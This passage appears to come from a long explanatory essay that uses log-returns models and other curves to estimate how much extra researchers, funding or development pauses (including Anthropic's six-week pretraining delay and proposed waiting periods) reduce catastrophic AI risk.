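These percentages are easier to judge when applied to a specific number of people. A field a hundred times today's size would have about 110,000 people. At 10 per cent per doubling, they would have about a two-thirds chance of solving the problem, or would remove about two thirds of the risk. If that seems far too optimistic, 10 per cent is too high. At 1 per cent, the same people would achieve only 7 per cent of the task, and anyone who finds that absurd has reason to think the figure is too low.

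The first column matters most for people who expect dangerous AI soon. At 21 per cent growth a year, the field would take about 12 years to become ten times as large. For someone who expects the outcome to be settled before then, an estimate of what 11,000 people could achieve is more useful than one for 1,000 times today's effort. Their estimate may not fit the log-uniform model. For example, if they think a solution needs at least 50 times today's effort, the next doubling is worth almost nothing, even if a thousandfold increase would probably succeed.

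The field grew from fewer than 100 people in Wiblin's profile to the 1,100 counted in 2025, which is at least 3.5 doublings. If each doubling solved 10 per cent of the original problem, this growth solved about 35 per cent of it; if each solved 1 per cent, it solved about 3.5 per cent. Someone who thinks the field has barely started on the hard part of alignment therefore has reason to hesitate before using 10 per cent for the next doubling, unless they have grounds to expect it to achieve more than the earlier ones did.

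Risk forecasts can't show how much the past doublings reduced the risk. The 80,000 Hours estimate of the risk went from between 1 and 10 per cent in 2017 to about 10 per cent in 2022, while the field was growing. But faster progress in AI could have raised the risk by more than safety work lowered it, and a forecaster in 2017 may already have allowed for some growth in the field.

### Safety work that raises the risk

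All of these figures are based on the assumption that more safety work lowers the risk. Michael Dickens told Hazem that the calculator's biggest omission was the possibility that safety work does net harm. He believes that much past safety research made AI easier to commercialise and so sped up its development. More tentatively, he suggests that research on making current models behave well may have displaced more important work on systems smarter than people.

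If safety work speeds up AI, the field has less time to grow before its results are needed. Suppose doubling the field's effort would solve 5 per cent of the problem, but the extra research also brings dangerous AI forward by 3.6 years, which is how long the technical field takes to double anyway. The field then loses the doubling it would have gained in those years, so the expansion achieves nothing.

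People have suggested other ways for safety work to do harm. Readers of Taylor's post worried that a respected safety field could give decision-makers false confidence, attract people into building more capable AI, or publish dangerous information. In the 2017 profile, Wiblin warned that policy research can easily do more harm than good. Someone who promotes the idea that AI gives countries a strategic advantage could make an arms race more likely.

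Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, argued in a reply to Hazem that even worthless research does harm because it takes up attention, and that the whole difficulty is having a positive effect at all.

To include harm in an estimate, let q be the chance that a doubling raises the risk, g the share of the risk it removes if it helps, and h the share it adds if it harms. Then

expected gain per doubling = (1 − q) × g − q × h

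In a reply to Dickens, Hazem gives an example in which doubling the work has a 90 per cent chance of lowering the risk by 10 per cent and a 10 per cent chance of raising it by 10 per cent. The expected gain is 9 − 1, or 8 per cent. The next table uses a gain of 5 per cent and varies both the chance of harm and its size.

| Chance of harm | Harm 0.3 times as large as the benefit | Equally large | Three times as large |
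|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 10% | 4.4% | 4% | 3% |
| 30% | 3.1% | 2% | −1% |
| 50% | 1.8% | 0% | −5% |

The expected gain is zero when q, the chance of harm, equals g/(g + h). This is 1/2 if harm and benefit are equally large, and 1/4 if the harm is three times as large as the benefit. According to a comment on Kwa's post, Luke Muehlhauser, a grantmaker in AI policy, has said that almost all the AI policy projects he examines are as likely to do net harm as net good. If the harm and benefit were also equally large, funding such projects at random would have an expected gain of zero.

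This correction applies only to estimates of the gain if the work helps. If a figure of 5 per cent already allows for the chance of harm, subtracting the harm would count it twice. The commenter who suggested 5 to 10 per cent didn't specify which kind of estimate they meant.

Rethink Priorities (2023) built the chance of harm into its cross-cause model, a tool for comparing charitable projects in global health, animal welfare and existential risk. The tool simulates each project many times, and in some simulations the project backfires. According to a comment on Hazem's post, the default inputs give a small AI alignment project a 96.4 per cent chance of having no effect. If it has one, there is a 70 per cent chance that the effect is good. In these defaults, a bad effect is 30 per cent as large as a good one. If B is the size of the good effect, the expected benefit is

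0.036 × (0.7 × B − 0.3 × 0.3 × B) ≈ 0.022 B

Without the chance of harm, the expected benefit would be about 0.025 B. The chance of harm lowers it by 13 per cent, and would lower it by 43 per cent if bad effects were as large as good ones. The 96.4 per cent chance of no effect lowers it far more in either case.

The tool also has defaults for an AI alignment project costing $8 billion to $20 billion. Rethink Priorities calculates that the project would reduce existential risk over the next century by about 0.6 per cent. Spread over ten years, the money would add $0.8 billion to $2 billion a year to the roughly $120 million that philanthropists spent on AI safety in 2024, which is three to four doublings. If the 0.6 per cent is a share of the risk, each doubling removes roughly 0.15 to 0.2 per cent of the risk. If it means 0.6 percentage points out of a 10-point risk, each doubling removes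 roughly 1.5 to 2 per cent of the risk. Both ranges are well below Hazem's 5 per cent.

One reader thought that $8 billion should achieve more. Rethink Priorities replied that money alone may not solve the technical problem, and that even if it did, getting companies and governments to adopt the solution would be extremely difficult. It also advised putting "very little trust" in the default inputs because its team had struggled to agree on them. The defaults are placeholders, so they are no better evidence for a low gain per doubling than the 2022 comment is for a higher one.

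The simulations show how hard it is to determine the sign of the effect. When the model allowed for a long future, its estimates of expected value switched between positive and negative from run to run, even with 150,000 simulations per run. They stabilized only after billions of simulations, because a few rare outcomes, in which a project prevents or causes extinction, account for most of the total. The model also treats its inputs as independent. Rethink Priorities warns that if projects were more likely to backfire in the futures where humanity would have spread fastest through space, their expected value could be massively negative.

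Dickens was unsure that adding a chance of harm to the calculator would help much. He advised people not to start a career in AI safety unless they can explain why past safety work did harm and how they will avoid repeating it. How much this advice helps depends on what the chance of harm represents. If 30 per cent of the field's work is harmful and people can learn to recognise it, a donor who avoids it can expect the full 5 per cent in the table above, while a doubling of the whole field would yield 2 per cent. But if there is a 30 per cent chance that the entire field does harm, choosing projects carefully won't help, and the donor should also expect 2 per cent.

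## Calculating the effect of a researcher, a larger field or a delay

Suppose AI carries a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, each doubling of effort solves 5 per cent of the problem, and 1,100 people work on it. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* gives the headcount, and the 5 per cent is the default in Hazem's calculator, a figure not based on data. Each doubling then lowers the risk by 0.5 percentage points (5 per cent of 10 per cent), so doubling the field to 2,200 people would reduce the risk to 9.5 per cent.

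The effect of one more person is the slope of the logarithmic curve at 1,100 people:

0.10 × 0.05 / (1,100 × ln 2) ≈ 0.0000066

One more researcher lowers the risk by 6.6 in a million, or about 1 in 152,000. Dividing the 0.5 percentage points from a doubling by 1,100 gives only 4.5 in a million, because that averages over all the newcomers, the last of whom lowers the risk by 3.3 in a million.

| Change in the field | People afterwards | Change in risk | Average per person added or lost |
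|---|---|---|---|
| Half the staff leave | 550 | 0.5 points higher | 9.1 in a million |
| One person joins | 1,101 | 0.00066 points lower | 6.6 in a million |
| 100 join | 1,200 | 0.063 points lower | 6.3 in a million |
| The field doubles | 2,200 | 0.5 points lower | 4.5 in a million |
| It grows eightfold | 8,800 | 1.5 points lower | 1.9 in a million |

If the curve is right, losing 550 people does as much harm as gaining 1,100 does good, so a funder who keeps existing groups from closing achieves about twice as much per person as one who doubles the field.

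The estimated effect of one more person is proportional to the gain per doubling, so the published range of 1 to 10 per cent gives an effect of 1.3 to 13 in a million.

### Dividing past achievements by headcount

A different mistake is to estimate everything the field has achieved and divide that by the number of people in it. If returns have been logarithmic since the field had r₀ people, and a is the constant in the curve, then

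average achievement per person = a ln(r/r₀) / r

while the next person adds a/r. The average is therefore ln(r/r₀) times too high as an estimate of what the next person will do.

Suppose progress began when the field had 10 people. The field has since doubled 6.8 times, to 1,100 people, and removed 3.4 percentage points of risk, an average of 31 in a million per person. That average is 4.7 times the 6.6 in a million that the next person would remove. If progress began with a single person, the ratio is 7.

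The mistake can also make the next researcher look worthless. If alignment is a single problem that nobody has solved yet, the field's achievements so far may be close to zero, and so may the average per researcher. But the next researcher still has some chance of helping to solve it.

### Work that has to finish in time

The figure of 6.6 in a million applies to someone who adds 1 part in 1,100 to the field's effort. If effort means the running total of researcher-years, few people can add that much. At 21 per cent growth a year, the total would reach about 16,400 researcher-years by the end of 2030, and 1 part in 1,100 of that is 15 researcher-years. Someone who works from 2026 to 2030 supplies five, and so lowers the risk by about 2.2 in a million.

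The calculation uses the total for 2030, not today's, because the marginal effect depends on all the work that people will do before they need the solution. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, points out that when returns are logarithmic, the marginal effect is proportional to 1/x, where x is that total.

The table applies this to one extra researcher-year, starting from the 6,300 researcher-years that the field would have accumulated by the end of 2025.

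| Solution needed by the end of | Total researcher-years by then | Effect of one extra researcher-year |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 9,300 | 0.78 in a million |
| 2030 | 16,400 | 0.44 in a million |
| 2035 | 42,600 | 0.17 in a million |
| 2045 | 287,000 | 0.025 in a million |

Dividing by the 6,300 researcher-years already done would give 1.1 in a million for every date, which is 45 times too high for 2045.

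Because nobody knows the date, the correct method is to average the last column over the possible dates. If all four dates are equally likely, the average is 0.35 in a million, and more than half of that comes from the 2027 scenario. Averaging the total work instead gives about 89,000 researcher-years, which wrongly implies 0.08 in a million, less than a quarter as much. Cotton-Barratt makes the same point, saying that the models need the expected value of 1/x, not 1 divided by the expected value of x.

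### Early and later scenarios

Cotton-Barratt uses this result to ask whether safety work should prepare for AI that arrives early or late. He defines "early" as people first having to deal with roughly human-level AI within 20 years (by 2035), and "later" as 20 to 70 years away. Preparing for early AI favours direct research on alignment, perhaps with assumptions about what the AI will look like, while later AI leaves time to recruit people whose careers take decades to produce results.

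His direct-value model assumes that extra work doesn't change how much anyone else does. It compares the value of a little extra work on each scenario:

early value / later value = (p_early / p_later) × (n_early / n_later) × (r_later / r_early)

Here p is the probability of the scenario, n is how relevant today's work will be to it, and r is the total work that people will do in time for it. n is higher for early scenarios because people have a better idea of what AI will look like in ten years than in fifty.

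His growth model makes the opposite assumption, that work attracts more work. If someone raises the total work done so far by 1 per cent, the total stays 1 per cent higher than it would have been, however long the field keeps growing. On a logarithmic curve, a 1 per cent increase is worth the same at any date, so the deadline drops out. The comparison then depends only on the probabilities and on h, the work people have already done on each scenario:

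early value / later value = (p_early / p_later) × (h_later / h_early)

Cotton-Barratt collected estimates of these ratios from researchers at the institute.

| Ratio | Estimates | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Probability, early to later | eight, from 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
| Relevance of today's work, early to later | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3 | 1.5 |
| Total work in time, later to early | 1.4, 5, 10, 20, 30 | 10 |
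| Work done so far, later to early | 1, 1.5, 3, 6.5, 10 | 3 |

With the medians, the direct-value model gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so work for early scenarios comes out about 3.3 times as valuable as work for later ones. The growth model gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so work for later scenarios comes out about 1.5 times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt meant the two models to err in opposite directions and expects the truth to lie between them.

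The estimates vary enough to reverse either result. If the other medians stay fixed, early work is better in the direct-value model when the later problem will receive more than about three times as much total work, and four of the five researchers thought it would. In the growth model, early work is better if people have already done more than 4.5 times as much work on the later problem, and only two of the five thought they had.

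The probability estimates are also from 2015. Someone who now thinks early and later AI are equally likely would get 15 from the direct-value model and 3 from the growth model, so both models would favour early scenarios.

The result also depends on the shape of the returns curve, since the factor of ten for total work appears only if returns diminish. If returns were linear, the direct-value model would give 0.33, favouring later scenarios by a factor of three. Cotton-Barratt acknowledges that the logarithmic assumption "was doing quite a bit of work".

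He tentatively concludes that people should prepare more for early AI. One of his other reasons is that few people want to spend twenty years on something that will look like a waste of time. If someone gives early AI a 1 per cent chance and it doesn't arrive, that estimate will probably look far too high in hindsight. He also concludes that work for later scenarios is useful mainly for the attention and further work it attracts, so people should design it with that in mind.

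### When other funders respond

The growth model assumes that one extra researcher-year in 2025 keeps the field's total proportionally higher. For that to happen, it would have to prompt enough work by other people to grow into 2.6 researcher-years by the end of 2030 and 45 by the end of 2045. This assumption seems too strong for typical work, because much of the field's growth probably comes from progress in AI itself, which would attract people anyway. It is more plausible for a training programme or a paper that opens up a new line of research.

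Other funders might also respond by giving less. In his essay on cost-effectiveness, Cotton-Barratt assumes for simplicity that they don't respond, but says this could be wrong in either direction. New work can show that an area is worthwhile and so attract money, or it can use up the best opportunities and discourage funders. He guesses that others won't react in the very short term, might or might not add money in the medium term, and might cut back in the long term.

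To include this, let s be the work that others add for each unit of extra work, with a negative value if they withdraw some. One more person then lowers the risk by

6.6 × (1 + s) in a million

If each new post leads other funders to pay for another, s is 1 and the effect doubles to 13 in a million. If they instead cut half a post for each new one, s is −0.5 and the effect falls to 3.3 in a million. Only responses that come in time count, so new donors that a grant attracts in 2032 add nothing to its effect if people need the solution by 2030.

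Other funders can spend the money they withdraw elsewhere, though. Suppose a donor pays for a new researcher, and another donor cuts half a post and spends the savings on something 80 per cent as good. AI safety gains half a researcher, worth 3.3 in a million, and the savings do the equivalent of another 2.6 elsewhere. The total is 5.9, only 10 per cent less than if the second donor hadn't reacted. So displacement halves the value of the donation for someone who cares only about AI risk, but matters much less to someone who thinks the other donor chooses well.

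The same reasoning applies to jobs. A researcher who takes a post that someone else would have filled adds only the difference between their contribution and the other candidate's, unless the other candidate finds other safety work.

### A pause as extra working time

Hiring more people and delaying dangerous AI are both ways to get more safety work done before that AI arrives. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress in AI capabilities so that risk prevention "has time to keep up" (Amodei, 2026).

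If total safety work grows by a fraction f each year, a delay of d years multiplies the total by (1 + f)^d. With a gain of g per doubling,

share of the risk removed = g × d × log₂(1 + f)

At 21 per cent annual growth, a year's delay adds log₂(1.21), or 0.275, doublings. If each doubling removes 5 per cent of the risk, the delay removes about 1.4 per cent of it, lowering a 10 per cent risk to about 9.86 per cent. A six-week delay removes about 0.16 per cent of the risk, or 0.016 percentage points.

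| Yearly growth of total safety work | Doublings added by a year's delay | Risk removed by a year | Risk removed by six weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.14 | 0.7% | 0.08% |
| 21% (technical staff) | 0.275 | 1.4% | 0.16% |
| 30% (policy and other non-technical staff) | 0.38 | 1.9% | 0.22% |
| 100% | 1 | 5% | 0.57% |

The last row might describe a field in which AI systems do a rapidly growing share of the safety research. But a pause would also hold back those systems, so the field might not keep growing that fast during the pause.

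These gains are much smaller than many supporters of a slowdown expect. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) quotes Amodei's argument that even an extra year or two could "greatly reduce the risk" of something going seriously wrong. In the example, two extra years remove less than 3 per cent of the risk. To halve it in two years at 21 per cent growth, each doubling would have to solve about 90 per cent of the problem. For a 12-month pause to achieve as much as Gan's model assumes, each doubling would have to solve 170 per cent, which is impossible.

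People who expect so much from a pause probably think that work done during it would be unusually useful, because researchers could study systems close to the dangerous ones instead of guessing what those systems will be like. Cotton-Barratt's models allow for this by weighting work by its relevance. If a researcher-year during the pause is worth three average earlier ones, a year's pause adds 63 per cent to the total and removes 3.5 per cent of the risk. If it is worth ten, the pause removes about 8 per cent. Anyone who believes that a year's pause would halve the risk must therefore reject either the 5 per cent figure or the logarithmic curve.

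In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) is less hopeful about short delays. He argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The United States is nowhere near that far ahead of China, so he thinks reaching that goal would probably also require an international agreement. In the example, ten extra years remove 14 per cent of the risk.

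### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining its next language model, the first stage of building it, by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

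If Anthropic's delay of one training run made dangerous AI arrive six weeks later, it would remove 0.16 per cent of the risk. But Lifland reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though the group thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic didn't stop its other research. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) quotes a footnote in which Amodei says that smaller-scale research will make up "some (but far from all)" of the delay. Lifland's estimate and Amodei's statement can both be true, because the next model could be several weeks late without delaying a later milestone by nearly as much.

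A delay of 2 to 3 days lowers the risk by 8 to 11 in a million, about as much as one or two people who each increase the field's effort by 1 part in 1,100.

Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. Amodei wants legislation to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days. Using the AI Futures Project's latest forecasting model, Gould and Bostock estimated that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) by 37 days, and a 60-day wait would delay it by 126 days. The effect is limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

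| Measure | Modelled delay | Share of the risk removed | Reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | 2–3 days | about 0.01% | 8–11 in a million |
| 14-day waiting period | 37 days | 0.14% | 140 in a million |
| 60-day waiting period | 126 days | 0.47% | 470 in a million |
| One-year delay of dangerous AI | 365 days | 1.4% | 1,400 in a million |

The rows are only roughly comparable, because the pretraining row is about dangerous capabilities and the waiting periods are about superintelligence, which comes later. Delays also grow from one milestone to the next. Lifland estimates that the 14-day wait, if used from now on, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

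The table also omits Anthropic's staff moves, which may be the most useful part of its announcement. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mainly from the teams that build its models, and was moving more than 100 others. If 100 of them each do five years of safety work by the end of 2030, they add 500 researcher-years to a total of 16,400. That lowers the risk by about 220 in a million, roughly 20 to 30 times as much as the 2 to 3 days. The estimate generously treats all their work as equivalent to the field's average safety research, but it leaves out any slowdown in AI progress from taking them off their old jobs.

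### Rivals, regulation and computing power

Treating a delay as extra working time assumes that everything else stays the same, but when one company pauses alone, its rivals can keep working. In an essay quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If a rival would have reached dangerous capabilities first, one company's delay gives the world no extra time.

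A delay could also raise the risk. One commenter on that post imagines an 80 per cent chance that things go well if Anthropic builds very powerful AI first, and 60 per cent if anyone else does. On those numbers, a delay adds 0.2 percentage points of risk for each percentage point it takes off Anthropic's chance of being first. Six weeks of extra safety work removes 0.016 points, so the delay would do net harm if it made Anthropic more than 0.08 percentage points less likely to be first.

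But rivals might also copy the delay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that when candidates join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. If dangerous AI arrived six weeks late because enough companies matched the pause and stopped their other capabilities research, the benefit would be 14 to 21 times that of a delay of 2 to 3 days.

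A delay also gives governments more time to act. Amodei's essay proposes laws requiring risk assessments, outside testing and limits on how fast companies use AI to improve AI. Suppose such laws would remove 5 per cent of the risk, and the delay makes them 1 percentage point more likely to take effect in time. The extra time for governments then removes 0.05 per cent of the risk, about five times as much as 2 to 3 days of extra research.

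The delay is also meant specifically to make the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) harder to steal and to improve the model's alignment. Better security could stop a less careful group from obtaining a powerful model, a benefit that a count of researcher-years leaves out. If Anthropic finishes an important safeguard just before training starts, the last few days of the delay could be worth much more than the first few. Amodei has said that the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

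A pause frees the chips that would have trained the next model. A company could use them for safety research, but it could also run experiments that make later models more capable, which would reduce the benefit of the pause. Another commenter wondered whether Anthropic had just pretrained some models and would have spent these weeks on later stages of training anyway, in which case the delay might be close to zero. New chips also keep arriving during a pause, so a company can resume with a larger training run and recover some of the lost time. If it recovers half, the benefit of the extra research time falls by about half.

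## Testing the estimate with other curves

The estimates for one researcher, a larger field and a pause all used a logarithmic curve with a gain of 5 per cent per doubling. Changing the curve while keeping the 5 per cent hardly affects the estimate for one researcher, but it can nearly triple the estimate for a tenfold expansion.

Sometimes an estimator knows enough to reject the logarithmic curve before calculating anything. One reader of Kwa's post calls the curve "essentially an ignorance prior", which people can abandon once they understand the structure of the problem.

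### Signs that returns are not logarithmic

One sign that a logarithmic curve fits poorly is a large fixed cost, as in the earlier example of a COVID vaccine. On a logarithmic curve, going from $1 million to $2 million would be as useful as going from $100 billion to $200 billion. In AI safety, suppose a method needs a trial on a large model, and the trial costs $100 million. Six doublings raise the budget from $1 million to $64 million, which is still too little for the trial. The seventh raises it to $128 million, which is enough.

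Early work may still matter if it persuades other people to pay for the rest. Suppose a $1 million pilot project raises the chance that governments will spend $100 billion on a vaccine by 1 in 10,000. The pilot is worth 1/10,000 of the vaccine's value, for 1/100,000 of its cost. Effects like this could bring expected returns back to something like a logarithmic curve. But the reader who gave the vaccine example thought this argument failed there, because governments were clearly going to spend far more than $2 million whatever the early work achieved. The argument is more convincing for a safety project that nobody else is about to fund.

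Yes-or-no decisions also have thresholds, as Fin Moorhouse points out in *Concave and convex altruism* (2022). Suppose a bill on AI testing needs 11 more votes, and winning over each legislator takes the same effort. If the campaigners know the number, winning over the first ten legislators achieves nothing unless they also win over an eleventh. If they think any number from 1 to 20 is equally likely, each legislator adds 5 percentage points to the chance of success, so returns are linear. Uncertainty about a threshold produces logarithmic returns only if the threshold could lie anywhere across several orders of magnitude.

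Steady unit costs are another sign that returns may be roughly linear rather than logarithmic, as in Kwa's example of a pile of rubbish in a backyard. For such cases, Kwa advises dropping neglectedness and directly estimating what share of the problem each extra dollar solves. One reader objected that only so many trucks fit in a yard, so returns eventually diminish even here. Running an established set of safety tests on each new AI model may also have roughly linear returns until the testers run out of models or computing power.

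A known minimum or maximum difficulty also changes the curve. Cotton-Barratt describes a task with a routine part that takes 1,000 researcher-years. If the rest could take anything from 1 to 10,000 researcher-years, with equal probability for each doubling, then increasing the total work from 1,000 to 2,000 researcher-years has a 75 per cent chance of success, and the next two doublings have 12 and 9 per cent.

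In Cotton-Barratt's opposite case, a slow, reliable method would take 100,000 researcher-years. Suppose people have already spent 10,000 and estimate a 50 per cent chance of finding a faster method before they reach 100,000. If that chance is spread evenly over the doublings, each of the next three adds 15 percentage points. The last stretch, from 80,000 to 100,000, is less than a third of a doubling but adds 55 points, because the slow method succeeds at the end of it. Someone who extrapolated from the first three doublings would predict only about 5 of those points.

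Other problems have no plan of attack. Kwa quotes the mathematician Richard Hamming, who said that nobody at Bell Labs worked on time travel, teleportation or antigravity, although any of them would have guaranteed a Nobel Prize. The laws of physics may forbid teleportation. Even if they allow it, nobody knows where to start, and a new researcher might do the most good by studying another part of physics in the hope that it leads to a new theory.

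In the comments, two people discussed how low this could push the chance of success. They imagined a school student who has spent 100 hours on a maths problem without solving it. One thought the student should usually have more than a 1 per cent chance of solving it in the next 100 hours, since they might find a trick. The other thought less than 1 per cent was reasonable for a student who had tried every known tool and couldn't learn new ones. The first then agreed that some problems fall below 1 per cent, but doubted that an academic field working on alignment would get stuck as easily as one student.

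This disagreement matters for the published figures of 1 to 10 per cent. Another comment quotes Rob Bensinger as saying that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit known for its pessimism about AI, saw no promising approach to the core problem. Someone who agrees should probably use a figure below 1 per cent for a doubling of current kinds of work.

### Small fields and increasing returns

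A field can also be too small to absorb money. One reader of Kwa's post investigated adaptation to extreme heat as a cause for donors and rejected it because there seemed to be no organisations to fund. In *A cause can be too neglected*, saulius (2020) argues that new fields need set-up work that established ones have already done. Nobody has the relevant knowledge, all the employees are beginners, and supporters have to be persuaded to care about something they have never heard of. If nobody works on the problem yet, adding the first person is an infinite proportional increase, so the three-factor formula breaks down.

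In *Complications in evaluating neglectedness*, Oesterheld (2017) expects the first $10,000 in most fields to go on setting priorities, organising, or projects that later turn out not to be the best ones. In an interview that saulius quotes, MacAskill says returns are "actually an S curve". If AI risk had appeared as a topic with no earlier discussion, people wouldn't have known what to do about it, so the first work would have gone into finding out where anyone could contribute.

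80,000 Hours is less sure. It thinks returns might increase at very small scales, but points out that the first work on a problem also shows whether the problem is worth pursuing, which could make that work more valuable than it looks. It considers increasing returns more likely within an organisation than across a whole field.

80,000 Hours' *Stop assuming ‘declining returns’ in small charities* explains why small charities can have increasing returns. A charity with one employee needs that person to do everything, while a larger one can hire specialists. Some costs, such as legal registration, are about the same at any size. The fifth employee can therefore easily achieve more than the fourth. A donor to a small AI safety group may face increasing returns even if the field as a whole has logarithmic ones. *ITN 201*, a 2025 forum post on mistakes in three-factor estimates, similarly warns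 that returns may differ at the scale on which someone works.

The table shows an invented S-shaped curve for a whole field. The share of the problem solved is E²/(E² + 80²), where E is the number of people in the field.

| People | Solved so far | Added by the next person | Added by the next doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5% | 0.32% | 4.3% |
| 20 | 5.9% | 0.56% | 14% |
| 40 | 20% | 0.80% | 30% |
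| 80 | 50% | 0.62% | 30% |
| 160 | 80% | 0.20% | 14% |
| 320 | 94% | 0.03% | 4.3% |

On this S-curve, each newcomer adds more than the one before until the field has about 46 people. Doubling a field of 10 people or a field of 320 solves 4.3 per cent of the problem, so the two fields have the same tractability. But a tenfold expansion solves another 59 per cent of the problem in the first field and only 6 per cent in the second. A donor can't tell from a figure for the next doubling whether the field is at the bottom of the curve or near the top.

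A rising gain per doubling doesn't prove that returns per person are increasing, either. If the share solved is E/(E + 80), where E is the number of people working on the problem, each new person adds less than the one before. Yet doubling from 10 people solves another 9 per cent of the problem, while doubling from 40 solves another 17 per cent. Any smooth curve that runs from nothing solved to everything solved has small gains per doubling at both ends.

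The AI safety field has probably passed the set-up stage. MacAskill thought in the interview that people had already built an infrastructure for AI work. A reader of saulius's post disagreed in 2021, arguing that nobody was yet building anything like dangerous AI, so research papers only informed more research papers. That argument is weaker now that AI companies use safety research in building and testing their models. The field has more than 1,100 people at 116 organisations, so a newcomer can usually join an existing team. Set-up still matters for new kinds of work and for a field that needs to start again because its methods don't work on more capable systems.

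Donors often follow the rule of funding whatever achieves the most with the next dollar, but this rule also fails when returns are increasing. Moorhouse compares it to climbing a hill by always taking the steepest step, which can leave someone on a low peak. Suppose a donor has $5 million. The first million given to project A lowers the risk by 4 in a million, and each further million achieves half as much as the last. Project B achieves nothing until someone has spent $3 million on equipment, after which each million lowers the risk by 10 in a million. A donor following the rule would give all the money to A and lower the risk by 7.75 in a million, but giving it all to B would lower the risk by 20 in a million.

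Five donors with $1 million each should fund B together, but none of them should fund it alone. Moorhouse suggests platforms that collect conditional pledges and return the money if a project misses its target. A commenter on saulius's post suggests estimating the effect of the whole sum a donor is ready to spend instead of the effect of one dollar.

### Five curves with the same next doubling

If none of these signs is present, an estimator can see how much the choice of curve matters by trying several. Let x be effort as a multiple of today's, and let progress be the share of today's remaining problem that has been solved. On each of the five curves below, the next doubling of effort solves 5 per cent.

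| Curve | Share solved by effort x | Marginal rate per unit of present effort | Solved by a tenfold increase | Effort that solves half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 0.05 log₂ x | 0.072 | 17% | 1,024 times today's |
| Fixed share of what remains | 1 − 0.95^(log₂ x) | 0.074 | 16% | about 11,700 times |
| Square root | 0.121(√x − 1) | 0.060 | 26% | 26 times |
| Linear | 0.05(x − 1) | 0.050 | 45% | 11 times |
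| Saturating exponential, half removable | 0.5(1 − 0.9^(x−1)) | 0.053 | 31% | never quite |

The marginal rate is the slope of the curve today. Dividing it by the number of people in the field gives the share of the problem that one more person solves. With 1,100 people and a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, one more person lowers the risk by between 4.5 in a million on the linear curve and 6.7 in a million on the curve that removes a fixed share of the remaining problem. The highest estimate is only about one and a half times the lowest, while raising the gain per doubling from 1 to 10 per cent multiplies every estimate by roughly ten.

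The estimates are close because a curve on which the next doubling solves 5 per cent has an average slope of 0.05 over that doubling. If returns diminish, the slope starts above the average and ends below it, but on all four curves with diminishing returns it changes so slowly that it starts close to 0.05.

Increasing returns lower the marginal rate instead. If progress grows with the square of effort, the rate is 0.033. If the 5 per cent comes all at once when effort reaches 1.9 times today's level, the rate is zero, although the next doubling still produces the full 5 per cent. An estimator therefore has to look for thresholds before relying on the closeness of the five results.

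The saturating exponential suits problems that extra work can only partly solve. *ITN 201* gives technical alignment research as an example, because its author thinks no amount of such research could bring the danger from rogue AI agents close to zero. Jones (2025), an economist at Stanford, uses a saturating curve in a model of spending on AI risk. In the table, half of the problem is removable, and each additional unit of present effort removes a tenth of what is left of that half. A hundredfold increase removes practically all of it, so anyone considering spending on that scale should put more work into estimating the floor than the effect of the next doubling.

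Some of the conclusions from the previous calculations also change with the curve.

| Question | Logarithmic | Square root | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk removed by one more person | 6.6 in a million | 5.5 in a million | 4.5 in a million |
| Benefit per person of preventing the loss of half the staff, compared with doubling the field | 2 times | 1.4 times | equal |
| Share of the risk removed by a one-year pause | 1.38% | 1.21% | 1.05% |
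| Share removed by a ten-year pause | 14% | 19% | 29% |
| Share removed if the field grows eightfold | 15% | 22% | 35% |

The case for keeping existing groups open before founding new ones depends partly on assuming logarithmic returns. If returns were linear, saving a post would be worth as much as creating one.

A one-year pause spent on ordinary safety work cannot halve the risk, whichever curve is used. At 21 per cent annual growth, the pause adds less than a doubling, so on any curve that keeps rising it solves less than the 5 per cent of the problem that a full doubling would solve.

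### Fixing the total instead

*Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* starts from the other end of the curve, assuming that 100,000 workers would lower the risk by 20 percentage points. If that total stays fixed, the choice of curve greatly changes the value of one more worker.

| Curve | Removed by the first 350 workers | Removed by the next doubling | One more person at 350 workers | One more person at 1,100 workers |
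|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 10 points | 1.2 points | 50 in a million | 16 in a million |
| Square root | 1.2 points | 0.49 points | 17 in a million | 9.5 in a million |
| Linear | 0.07 points | 0.07 points | 2 in a million | 2 in a million |

At 350 workers, the logarithmic estimate is 25 times the linear one. All three curves reach 20 points at 100,000 workers, but the logarithmic curve attributes half of that progress to the first 350, whereas the linear curve spreads it equally over all 100,000. Fixing the progress from the next doubling determines a curve's slope near today's effort but not its total at much higher effort, and fixing that total leaves the slope near today's effort undetermined.

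The gap narrows as the field grows. With 1,100 workers, the logarithmic estimate is eight times the linear one, and with about 8,700 workers they are equal. Beyond that, one more person is worth more on the linear curve.

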